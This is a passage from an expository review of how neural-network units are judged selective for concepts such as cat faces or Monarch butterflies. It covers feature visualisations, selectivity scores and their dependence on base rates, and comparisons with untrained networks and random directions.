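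The scores may also overstate how much people understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-choice test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another. They could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. This doesn't invalidate the advantage of natural images, which Borowski and colleagues also found without any weakly activating examples.

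Colin and colleagues then removed the shortcut by asking participants to click where in a new photograph a feature would be active, or to describe the feature in words. Each feature was a combination of units rather than a single unit. On a scale where chance is 50, participants scored 86 for a network trained with labels and 71 for DINOv2, a network of similar size trained without them. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions agreed least for that network, so confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

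### Synthesised pictures that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a unit's synthesised picture can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They built a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with 99.49% accuracy and switches behaviour accordingly. In one example, the resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthesised picture shows a doughnut. When they gave a whole layer false pictures in this way, the network's classification accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With another method, they made the pictures of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

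Nobody tampered with the 2012 network, so their check on an ordinary network is more relevant. They chose units whose preferred class was already known and compared how the network processed photographs of that class and the synthesised picture for it. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for the two were about as different as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only near the end. The synthesised picture therefore activated the unit strongly through largely different processing from the photographs. One could run the same check on the cat-face unit by comparing how the first two stages respond to its synthesised image and to photographs of cats.

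Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations guarantees almost nothing about the response to any other input, not even whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and the 82% accuracy in the earlier experiment shows that pictures are often informative in practice. The researchers recommend using synthesised pictures to explore what a unit might do, but not to confirm it.

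The strongest possible stimulus may also be an unusual example of its kind. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised images for a model that predicts activity in a face-selective region of the human brain. The predicted response to these images was about four times the predicted response to an ordinary photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret such images as exaggerated stimuli rather than typical faces.

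Later methods often add terms that push the image toward a natural appearance, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that these hand-made terms can introduce outside bias. The optimisation problem in the 2012 paper has the advantage of using only the limit on length, so any resemblance to a cat in the cat picture did not come from a built-in preference for natural images.

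### When a model judges the pictures

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to automate them. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel gave the two-choice test to a program that measures how similar two images look. The program compares each new photograph with the strongly and weakly activating examples and picks the better match. Its scores correlated with human scores for the same units at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The team applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. But the program also relies on the weakly activating examples, so it can probably succeed by elimination, as people can.

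*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a model that processes both images and text to judge whether a unit responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. The model receives the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most. Using a model instead of a human viewer does not solve the sampling problem, since 20 images are only 0.04% of the set.

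A better use of a model is to have it predict activations from its own label, since a label that merely sounds right will produce bad predictions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a model looks at the images that activate a feature and writes a one-sentence label, such as "green vegetation". It then receives descriptions of new image patches and predicts from the label how strongly each patch will activate the feature.

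### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

The best argument for pictures is that they can reveal something nobody thought to test. A test with labelled cats measures only how well a unit separates cats from the other images. If the unit also responds to owls, the owls only add a few errors to the total. A page of the unit's top images from a broad collection would show them at once. Colin and colleagues make a similar point about Network Dissection, which compares units with a fixed list of labelled concepts and so cannot identify a concept missing from the list.

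Borowski and colleagues note that some units respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and that images from the extremes of a unit's activation range may miss a feature that produces only, say, 70% of the maximum activation. It therefore helps to show images from several levels of that range as well as the top.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tests hypotheses drawn from neurons' favourite images, using computer models of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. The researchers collect the images that most excite or suppress a neuron, turn them into a verbal hypothesis, generate new images from that description and measure whether the model neuron responds as predicted. For the 2012 unit, the hypothesis would be "cat faces", and the new images would need to include cats unlike those in the original test.

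## How the choice of score changes the verdict

Pictures suggest what a unit responds to, but a claim that the unit is selective also needs a numerical score. Researchers have used at least nine such scores, and the same unit can do very well on some and very badly on others. This is partly because the scores measure different things and partly because some depend heavily on the base rate.

### An invented cat-face unit

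To compare the scores, suppose that a cat-face unit has only three possible activations, with these frequencies:

| Activation | Share of cat images | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 40% | 9.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |

If activations of 5 or more count as "cat", the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. These rates are close to one of the pairs that could have produced the 2012 cat-face unit's accuracy of 74.8%. We could test the unit on two sets of a million images each. Cats appear in 35% of the first set, about the same share as in the 2012 test, and in 0.1% of the second.

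### Scores at a single threshold

Accuracy is 76% on the set with many cats and 90% on the set with few. Always answering "no" would score 65% on the first set and 99.9% on the second, so the measured accuracy is above this baseline only on the first set.

Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, $h-f$. It is 0 for a unit that ignores the image and 1 for a perfect detector. Powers prefers it to accuracy, precision, recall and F1, because a system with lower informedness can score higher on any of those. The invented unit's informedness is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 on both sets.

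F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both show a cat and lie above the threshold by the number that do either. With $TP$ for cats above the threshold, $FP$ for other images above it and $FN$ for cats below it,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}\qquad\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Neither formula counts the negatives that the unit correctly rejects, so many easy negatives can't inflate these scores the way they inflate accuracy. With many cats, the three counts are 175,000, 65,000 and 175,000, which give an F1 of 0.59 and an IoU of 0.42. With few cats, the counts are 500, 99,900 and 500, and the scores fall to 0.01 and 0.005. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both scores always rank units in the same order.

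Researchers often compute IoU over pixels instead of whole images. In *Network Dissection* (2017), each unit's threshold is the activation it exceeds at 0.5% of all image locations. A unit counts as a detector if the IoU of its active region and the concept's labelled pixels is above 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. The cut-off is stricter than it looks, because the fixed threshold limits the IoU that any unit can reach. If a concept covers 5% of all locations, a unit that is active at only 0.5% of them can reach an IoU of at most 0.1. No unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of locations.

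A unit with a low pixel IoU can also classify images well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a unit with an IoU of 9% for airplanes. A threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other object classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of negatives correctly rejected, so 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

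### Scores from top images and averages

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced top-60 precision in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They took the 60 images that most activated a unit and showed online workers only the regions responsible. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The share that fitted was the unit's precision, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Later researchers adopted 75% as the cut-off for an "object detector". Because the score covers only a unit's top images, it can't reveal a poor hit rate.

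For the invented unit, more than 60 images tie at an activation of 10, so this example assumes the top 60 are drawn at random from them. In the image set with many cats, 35,000 cat images and 650 others have this activation, so about 59 of the 60 will show cats. In the set with few cats, 100 cat images and 999 others have it, so only five or six of the 60 will show cats. The unit therefore counts as an object detector on the first set but not on the second.

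Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed class-conditional mean selectivity from neuroscience. It compares a unit's mean activation for one class, $\mu_c$, with its mean for all other images, $\mu_o$:

$$\text{mean selectivity}=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_o}{\mu_c+\mu_o}$$

The invented unit's means are 3 and 0.505, so it scores 0.71 on both sets. Morcos and colleagues caution that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low. The index also requires activations that can't be negative, but contrast normalisation in the 2012 network subtracts neighbouring values, so its outputs can be. Means of 1 and −0.5, for example, would give a meaningless score of 3.

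Correlation treats the label as a number (1 for a cat, 0 for anything else) and measures how closely activation follows it. If $p$ is the base rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the activations over all images, then

$$r=\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_o)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

The result is 0.46 with many cats and 0.05 with few.

### Areas under curves

The remaining two scores do not require choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve is the probability that a random cat image has a higher activation than a random image without a cat, with ties counting half. For the invented unit, the cat image has the higher activation 46% of the time and ties 49% of the time, so the area is 0.70.

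The precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against the hit rate instead. A common way to calculate its area is

$$\text{PR area}=\sum_i (h_i-h_{i-1})\times\text{precision}_i$$

where $i$ runs through the thresholds from the highest to the lowest and $h_0$ is 0. With many cats, the hit rate rises from 0 to 10%, then to 50%, then to 100%, with precisions of 98%, 73% and 35%, and the area is 0.56. With few cats, it is 0.01.

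| Score | 35% cats | 0.1% cats |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 90% |
| Top-60 precision | 98% | 9% |
| Mean selectivity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Informedness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ROC area | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PR area | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| IoU | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| Correlation | 0.46 | 0.05 |

The unit's responses to cat images are identical in both columns, as are its responses to other images. Three scores also stay the same, but five fall sharply and accuracy rises.

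Researchers disagree about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall (PR) curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, favour PR curves. In their example, a classifier with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40% has a precision of 60% on 10 positives and 10 negatives but 33% on 5 positives and 15 negatives, while its point on the ROC curve stays the same. They worry that a good ROC curve will lead readers to expect most of the classifier's positive answers to be right.

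Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, regard the same stability as a strength. They simulated classifiers at three base rates and found that the ROC area stayed constant while the PR area changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from the PR area, or dividing by it, did not remove this dependence on the base rate.

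McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong basis for choosing. They show that

$$\text{ROC area}=1-\mathbb{E}[f(t)]\qquad\text{PR area}=1-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

where $t$ is the activation of a randomly chosen positive, $f(t)$ is the false-alarm rate with the threshold at $t$, and $q(t)$ is the share of all images above $t$. Near the top of the ranking, $q(t)$ is small, so false alarms there lower the PR area a great deal. The ROC area gives false alarms the same weight wherever they occur. Someone who will look only at the first page of search results should therefore care more about the PR area, whatever the base rate.

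McDermott and colleagues also prove that the PR area can favour groups in which positives are common. If a test combined Flickr photographs that often show cats with street scenes that rarely do, choosing the unit with the best PR area could mostly reward performance on the Flickr photographs.

For a published test of a unit, the ROC curve is more useful than either area because readers can calculate precision from it at any base rate. Much of the full ROC area comes from false-alarm rates that no one would accept in a search for rare cats. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area only up to a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 10%. For the invented unit, this partial area is 0.63 when rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

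### The Monarch butterfly units

The scores disagree just as much for real units. Gale and colleagues studied AlexNet, an image classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. This made the test easier to pass, because it left out the images the network found hardest. They then scored 5,210 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and in fc6 and fc7, the two hidden layers after it.

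The choice of score largely determines which units look most selective. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. (Precision here was the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that belonged to a single ImageNet class, so nobody had to name a theme.) Across all the units, top-60 precision correlated at 0.38 with mean selectivity, and both correlated at about 0.15 with the unit's highest informedness.

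Mean selectivity produced some of the oddest results. One fc6 unit scored 0.93 for a class, although only one of its top 100 images came from that class. An fc7 unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans. Constructed examples show how the score and the top images can disagree. If only one image activates a unit, mean selectivity for that image's class is a perfect 1. If every image activates the unit strongly but images of one class do so slightly more, the score for that class can be as low as 0.06, even though all the top images belong to it.

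No unit came close to the localist standard of perfect separation. Gale and colleagues set each unit's threshold just above its highest activation for any image outside the class, then measured the share of the class above that threshold. The best result in the network was 8%, from a unit for Monarch butterflies with a top-60 precision of 0.97. This measure is very harsh, because one strange or mislabelled photograph among some 720,000 can ruin a unit's score. But the results were also poor when the researchers allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from outside the class.

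Their main example is another Monarch unit, fc6.1199. Its mean selectivity is 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images are Monarchs, so it easily passes the 75% test. But those 59 are fewer than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all.

Units with clean top images don't always have such a low hit rate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied features of a language model, each a learned combination of its units. They had another model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then counted how many activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly written texts probably don't explain these failures, because human raters judged 79% of the texts that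 failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves. The share of features with low hit rates might be higher without filtering, since Tian and colleagues had excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled, including rare ones.

### What "99% false alarms" means

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. As part of their case, they report that more than 99% of the images that activate fc6.1199 at the threshold with the highest informedness are "false alarms". They define the false-alarm rate in the usual way, but this figure is 1 minus precision, the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs.

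The two can't be the same, because a false-alarm rate of 99% would limit the unit's informedness to 0.01, and its informedness is 0.82. The unit has zero activation for 72 of the 1,241 Monarchs, so its hit rate at any threshold above zero is at most 94%. Its false-alarm rate is therefore at most 94% − 82% = 12%.

Even so, 12% of the 720,295 other photographs is about 88,000 images, compared with 1,169 Monarchs. Up to 98.7% of the images above the threshold are therefore not Monarchs, slightly less than the published figure. The percentage is so high mainly because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the set. The table shows how the same unit would score if Monarchs were as common as cats were in the 2012 test.

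| Unit fc6.1199 | Threshold at the top 60 images | Threshold with the highest informedness |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 5% | 82% to 94% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0001% | at most 12% |
| Precision, 0.17% Monarchs | 98% | at least 1.3% |
| Precision, 35% Monarchs | over 99.9% | at least 81% |

At a base rate of 35%, fc6.1199's accuracy would be at least 90%, compared with 74.8% for the 2012 cat-face unit. Its informedness is also higher, because the cat-face unit's accuracy implies an informedness of at most about 0.61 at any threshold the team tried. The comparison is not entirely fair, because AlexNet learned from photographs labelled as Monarchs and the test used photographs that it had classified correctly. Still, anyone who accepts the 2012 units as face and cat detectors because of their accuracy should also accept fc6.1199 as a Monarch detector.

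This supports the claim that the unit separates Monarchs from most other photographs, but not the claim that it responds only to Monarchs. The unit still isn't useful for finding them in ImageNet. At the threshold with the highest informedness, a user might have to look through 75 wrong images for each right one. At the top-60 threshold, nearly every image would be right, but the user would miss 95% of the Monarchs.

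Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is "a terminological point". One could require perfect classification, require only a threshold with more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, or defend something weaker, though they think the term implies more than detecting 8% of a class without error. Whether a unit meets the second standard again depends on the base rate. Fc6.1199 meets it if 35% of the images are Monarchs, but in their image set it would need to detect over half of the Monarchs with a false-alarm rate below about 0.16%.

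### Synthesised images and bus units

Gale and colleagues also checked whether people's interpretations of synthesised images agree with the numerical scores. For each of 3,299 units, they used a generator network to produce 100 realistic images. Five or six people judged whether each unit's images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the judges said yes for only 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units, compared with 59.3% of the output units, which training assigns to particular classes.

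When people agreed on an object in a hidden unit's images, the object often differed from the unit's preferred class. For conv5, the object matched the class of the most activating photograph 34% of the time and never matched the class with the highest mean selectivity. Everyone saw dogs in one unit's images, and its top photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but its highest mean selectivity was for computer monitors. The lack of an agreed object doesn't show that the other units are meaningless, because people had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

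To see whether newer networks do better, the researchers examined 49 units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that earlier work had labelled as bus detectors by the pixel IoU rule. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. Nearly all the bus photographs activated the units, but so did many other images. No unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and the unit with the highest IoU for buses in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had none.

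Two scores clearly conflict for that last unit. Its mean activation for buses was about three times its mean for other images, yet other things activated it most. The result of 58 in 100 is much weaker evidence against selectivity. Buses made up only 0.3% of the photographs, so a random 100 would probably contain none. If buses made up 35%, the same threshold would give a precision of more than 99%, although it would still miss about four-fifths of the buses.

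### Can a score tell a cat unit from an animal unit?

Oikarinen and colleagues reasoned that if "cat" is the right label for a unit, a good score should drop when the label is made too narrow or too broad. Their missing-labels test narrows the label by removing a random half of the positive labels. Their extra-labels test broadens it by adding the label to random images until the number of positives doubles. To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases, both for real units and for ideal units that match a concept perfectly.

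Of the 18 scores they tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity (here between the list of activations and the list of labels), PR area, F1 and IoU. These researchers swap the usual meanings of precision and recall, and they reverse the two areas in the same way. The PR area that passed is the reversed one. The usual version was borderline because it passed with real units but failed for an ideal unit that is active on almost exactly half the images.

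The table uses the ordinary meanings and shows how far below 1 each score falls for an ideal unit at the two base rates used earlier.

| Score | Name used by Oikarinen and colleagues | Missing labels, 35% | Missing labels, 0.1% | Extra labels, 35% | Extra labels, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.0005 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Hit rate | Precision | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision | Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
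| ROC area | Inverse AUC | 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PR area | Inverse AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| F1 | F1-score | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU | IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | Correlation | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Accuracy fails on rare concepts because the changed labels affect so few images. If cats appear in 0.1% of images, removing half the cat labels changes the right answer for only 0.05% of the set. The ROC area fails the missing-labels test for a similar reason. The unit still responds to every cat that keeps its label, and the unlabeled cats are such a small share of the negatives that the false-alarm rate hardly rises. When the concept appears in 35% of images, close to the base rate in the 2012 test, removing half the labels turns more than a fifth of the negatives into false alarms. Accuracy and ROC area then drop clearly, so their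 failure on rare concepts is a weaker objection to the 2012 test than it sounds.

A unit's response to look-alikes is still a serious objection to calling it selective, even if the look-alikes are rare. Suppose a unit responds equally to cats and foxes, and to nothing else, in a collection where each appears in 0.1% of the images. Its hit rate for cats is 100%, its false-alarm rate is about 0.1%, and its ROC area is 0.9995. By those measures, it is a nearly perfect cat detector. But its precision is only 50% and its F1 is 0.67, because half the images it responds to show foxes.

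No score can both be independent of the base rate and pass the missing-labels test. A score that depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and changes smoothly with them, must be close to its maximum for a unit with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate near zero. An overly broad unit can come arbitrarily close to those rates if the concept is rare enough. Informedness has this weakness too, although Powers is right that it measures how much better than chance a unit is more fairly than accuracy does. Scores that pass the missing-labels test vary with the base rate, so comparing F1 between tests with different shares of cats can be misleading.

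Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score picked out the correct label for units whose function they already knew, mostly output units. Correlation did best on average, followed by cosine similarity. But when they added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity became almost useless, while the other scores didn't change. They therefore prefer correlation. They caution that passing their tests doesn't prove a score is good, and that hidden units may differ from output units.

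### Scores to report together

A report on a cat-face unit should begin with the hit rate and false-alarm rate at a stated threshold, and an ROC curve that shows low false-alarm rates in enough detail to be useful when cats are rare. It should then give the precision on the test together with the test's base rate, and the precision at the base rate expected in use. The second precision figure is reliable only if the non-cat images in use resemble the distractors in the test, because a different mix can change the false-alarm rate.

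F1 or correlation is useful for comparing how well labels such as "cat", "pet" and "furry animal" fit the same unit on the same images. A count of cats among the top 60 images is worth including if the report also gives the share of all cats that appear in those 60. Mean selectivity and accuracy add little, though accuracy helps with comparisons to older work if the score for always answering "no" appears beside it.

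The 2012 team could have provided most of this with very little extra work. They had already tried 20 thresholds for every unit, and a small table could have shown how many cats and distractors scored above each one.

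## Comparison with untrained networks and random directions

A high score for a cat-face unit is hard to interpret without two comparisons. Researchers repeat the search in an untrained network of the same design. If they find an equally good unit there, learning did not create the selectivity. They also repeat the search over random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of the layer's activations. If these typically score as well as the unit, the unit isn't special.

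### Face-selective units without training

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found units in an untrained network that respond more strongly to faces than to other images. They gave the five convolutional layers of AlexNet random weights and showed the network greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They matched the six classes for brightness, contrast, size and position so that these properties alone would not distinguish the faces.

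A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to 200 faces than to 200 pictures from each of the other classes (P < 0.001, with no correction for the number of units tested). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (about 0.6%) met this criterion, with a standard deviation of 63.

Luck in the choice of pictures can't explain most of these units. If none of the layer's 43,264 units had a real preference between faces and chairs, about 1 in 2,000 would still pass that comparison, or about 22 units, and fewer would pass all the comparisons. But a real preference can be weak. A random filter still computes some property of an image, and faces differ from chairs in many ways. With so many units, some will happen to compute a property that faces have more of.

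Baek and colleagues also found selective units for 39 of 1,000 ImageNet classes, including gazania flowers. Classes whose pictures formed a tighter cluster in the layer's activations tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). They suggest that objects with a simple, consistent layout, such as faces, are the most likely to have selective units by chance.

The untrained units also had two properties that Le and colleagues had presented as evidence about their face unit. Their synthesised preferred images had a face-like layout, and their preference for faces persisted through fairly large changes in size, position and rotation. So neither property shows that a unit learned anything. The tolerance probably comes largely from AlexNet's design, which applies the same filters everywhere and pools the results. The 2012 network also pools but doesn't share filters, so its untrained version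 might be less tolerant, but Le and colleagues measured tolerance only after training.

After training on images that included a labelled class of faces, AlexNet had fewer face-selective units than the untrained network, but the remaining units preferred faces more strongly. Someone who only counted units would conclude that training on faces had reduced face selectivity.

### An objection to the untrained units

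In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) dispute the finding. They searched 20 untrained networks (four designs, each with five sets of random weights) for units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. They used a stricter standard, which required a t-value above 7 (the difference between the two average responses divided by its standard error) in the comparison with each other category. They then checked the selected units on a separate set of images.

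None of the untrained networks met this standard for all three categories, whereas units selective for each category appeared reliably in 35 trained networks. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 3, they found units that passed in the untrained networks, but those units' preferences didn't consistently hold for the new images. They conclude that training is essential.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. They report in their methods section that "several" of the untrained networks had no units above the strict threshold, which suggests that others had some. The threshold of 3 is also slightly laxer than the one in the earlier experiment, so it would admit units with weaker preferences, which are less likely to carry over to new images. Baek and colleagues did test their units on four sets of new faces and found that they still preferred faces to other objects. Both experiments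 showed weak preferences in untrained networks, and the disagreement is over whether those preferences count as "selectivity".

Both experiments tested average responses. Dipani and Ratan Murty also note that a unit can pass such a test even if it responds to everything and only slightly more to faces.

### One scale for all the results

The best unit in the untrained 2012 network classified faces with 67.0% accuracy, barely above the 64.8% for always answering "no". This sounds incompatible with hundreds of face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet, but the two results use different criteria. Baek and colleagues measure the strength of a preference with an index that makes comparison possible:

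$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{face}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{face}}^2+\sigma_{\text{other}}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean response and $\sigma$ a standard deviation, so $d$ is the gap between the averages relative to the typical spread. Suppose that the activations for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Then $d$ determines the ROC area and, for a base rate $p$, the best possible accuracy:

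$$\text{ROC area}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)\qquad \text{accuracy}=p\,\Phi(d-t)+(1-p)\,\Phi(t)\qquad t=\frac d2+\frac1d\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, and $t$ is the best threshold, measured in standard deviations above the mean for the other images. The table's rows for the two pass marks are calculated from the significance thresholds and the number of images per class. The rows for 2012 are calculated by working backwards from the published accuracies. The figures are approximate because real activations may not follow normal distributions.

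| | Index $d$ | ROC area | Accuracy at 35% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of Baek and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.60 | 65.0% |
| Pass mark of Dipani and Ratan Murty | 0.6 | 0.66 | 66.8% |
| Best cat unit, untrained 2012 network | 0.5 | 0.64 | 66.0% |
| Best face unit, untrained 2012 network | 0.6 | 0.66 | 67.0% |
| Best cat unit, trained 2012 network | 1.2 | 0.80 | 74.8% |
| Best face unit, trained 2012 network | 1.7 | 0.89 | 81.7% |

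A unit that just meets Baek and colleagues' pass mark would beat "always no" by only 0.2 points in the 2012 test. The best face unit in the untrained 2012 network prefers faces strongly enough that it would probably have passed their test. The results are consistent because a preference can be statistically unmistakable but almost useless for classification. The stricter pass mark is close to the best that the untrained 2012 network achieved, which may be why untrained networks so rarely meet it.

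The trained units are well above both baselines, so learning created most of their selectivity, though not necessarily from examples of the concept. When Le and colleagues retrained their network without the frames that contained faces, it still had a unit 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the best untrained one. That is over a third of the 14.7 points gained by training on all the frames, although some faces may have remained after the removal.

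### Random directions

A layer with $n$ units produces $n$ activations for an image, which together form a point in $n$-dimensional space. Each unit's activation is one coordinate of that point. A random direction gives a randomly weighted sum of all the coordinates, and researchers can find the images that maximize this sum just as they find the images that most activate a unit.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions in activation space. They used AlexNet and a network trained on handwritten digits, and tested both on images held out from training. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. For example, one random direction in the digit network favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as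 a whole rather than in individual units. If this is also true of the 2012 network, many other directions would have looked as meaningful as the cat-face unit.

Szegedy and colleagues judged their pictures by eye. Bolukbasi and colleagues later obtained a similar result for BERT with annotators who didn't know which sentences were top-activating, so wishful thinking probably doesn't fully explain the finding. Szegedy and colleagues used the 2012 YouTube network elsewhere in their paper, but they don't show random directions for it.

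Coherent top images are weak evidence here, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer has a cat unit, $A$, with activations spread evenly from 5 to 10 for cats and 0 for everything else, and a dog unit, $B$, that responds to dogs in the same way. On the direction $0.8A+0.6B$, cats score from 4 to 8 and dogs from 3 to 6. Every image above 6 shows a cat, so the top images look just as coherent as those for unit $A$. But a threshold low enough to include all the cats would also include two-thirds of the dogs, whereas a threshold on unit $A$ can include all the cats and no dogs.

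### Rotating a layer

*Network Dissection* replaced the visual judgement with a count. The researchers compared 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, with the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They treated each filter, at all its positions in the image, as one unit. As before, a unit matched a concept if its pixel IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04. If several concepts qualified, the unit was assigned the one with the highest IoU. The layer's score was the number of different concepts that its units matched, so ten units that matched "dog" added only one to the score.

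They then applied a random rotation to the layer, which replaces the 256 units with 256 new directions at right angles to one another, each a mixture of the old units. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could rotate the activations back. The count fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the count should have stayed about the same.

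In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the count fell in both. To check that the rotated layer was just as useful, they retrained AlexNet's later layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy at recognising places was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the unrotated ones.

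One of their examples explains much of the earlier result. The top images for one rotated direction looked like those of a consistent head detector, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. Like the cat-and-dog mixture above, the direction worked well as a detector at its highest activations and less well at lower ones.

The rotation test is fair because it compares 256 units with 256 directions, and it is strong evidence that units in this kind of network align better with nameable concepts than random directions do. Still, the 80% figure may exaggerate the difference. A unit with an IoU of 0.05 falls below the cut-off if rotation lowers it to 0.03, so a modest loss of overlap across many units can remove most of the matches. Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the counts but not the ranking of networks. The test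 also doesn't show that a unit is the best direction for its concept, since a combination of units chosen using labels might do better.

The training method also affects how special the units are. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, significantly lowered the number of matched concepts without hurting accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this technique lets the network rotate its axes easily as it learns.

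There is also reason to expect special units in the 2012 network, because its training favours some axes over others. Rotating the outputs of filters that see the same image patch in one stage would leave the reconstruction error unchanged if the reconstruction weights rotated to match. But it would change the sparsity penalty, because these filters belong to different pools and a rotation can spread activity from one pool over several. The favoured axes may not correspond to cats, and Le and colleagues report no test of random directions in the network's top layer.

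### Networks trained without category labels

Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to 12 self-supervised networks, nearly all based on AlexNet. These networks were trained on tasks such as colouring grey images, solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. They had many units that matched textures but relatively few that matched objects. The network trained with labels to recognise places matched the most concepts.

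This makes the 2012 units look like exceptions, though plausible ones. The jigsaw and colouring networks had units for people's heads, and the sound network had some object and part detectors, since recognising people and cars helps with its task. *Network Dissection* also shows a unit for people in a network trained to generate videos. The researchers think units come to represent whatever helps with the training task. The colouring network, for example, received only colourless images and had almost no units for colours. None of the 12 tasks was the one used in 2012, so these results give only a rough idea of what to expect from that task.

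### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

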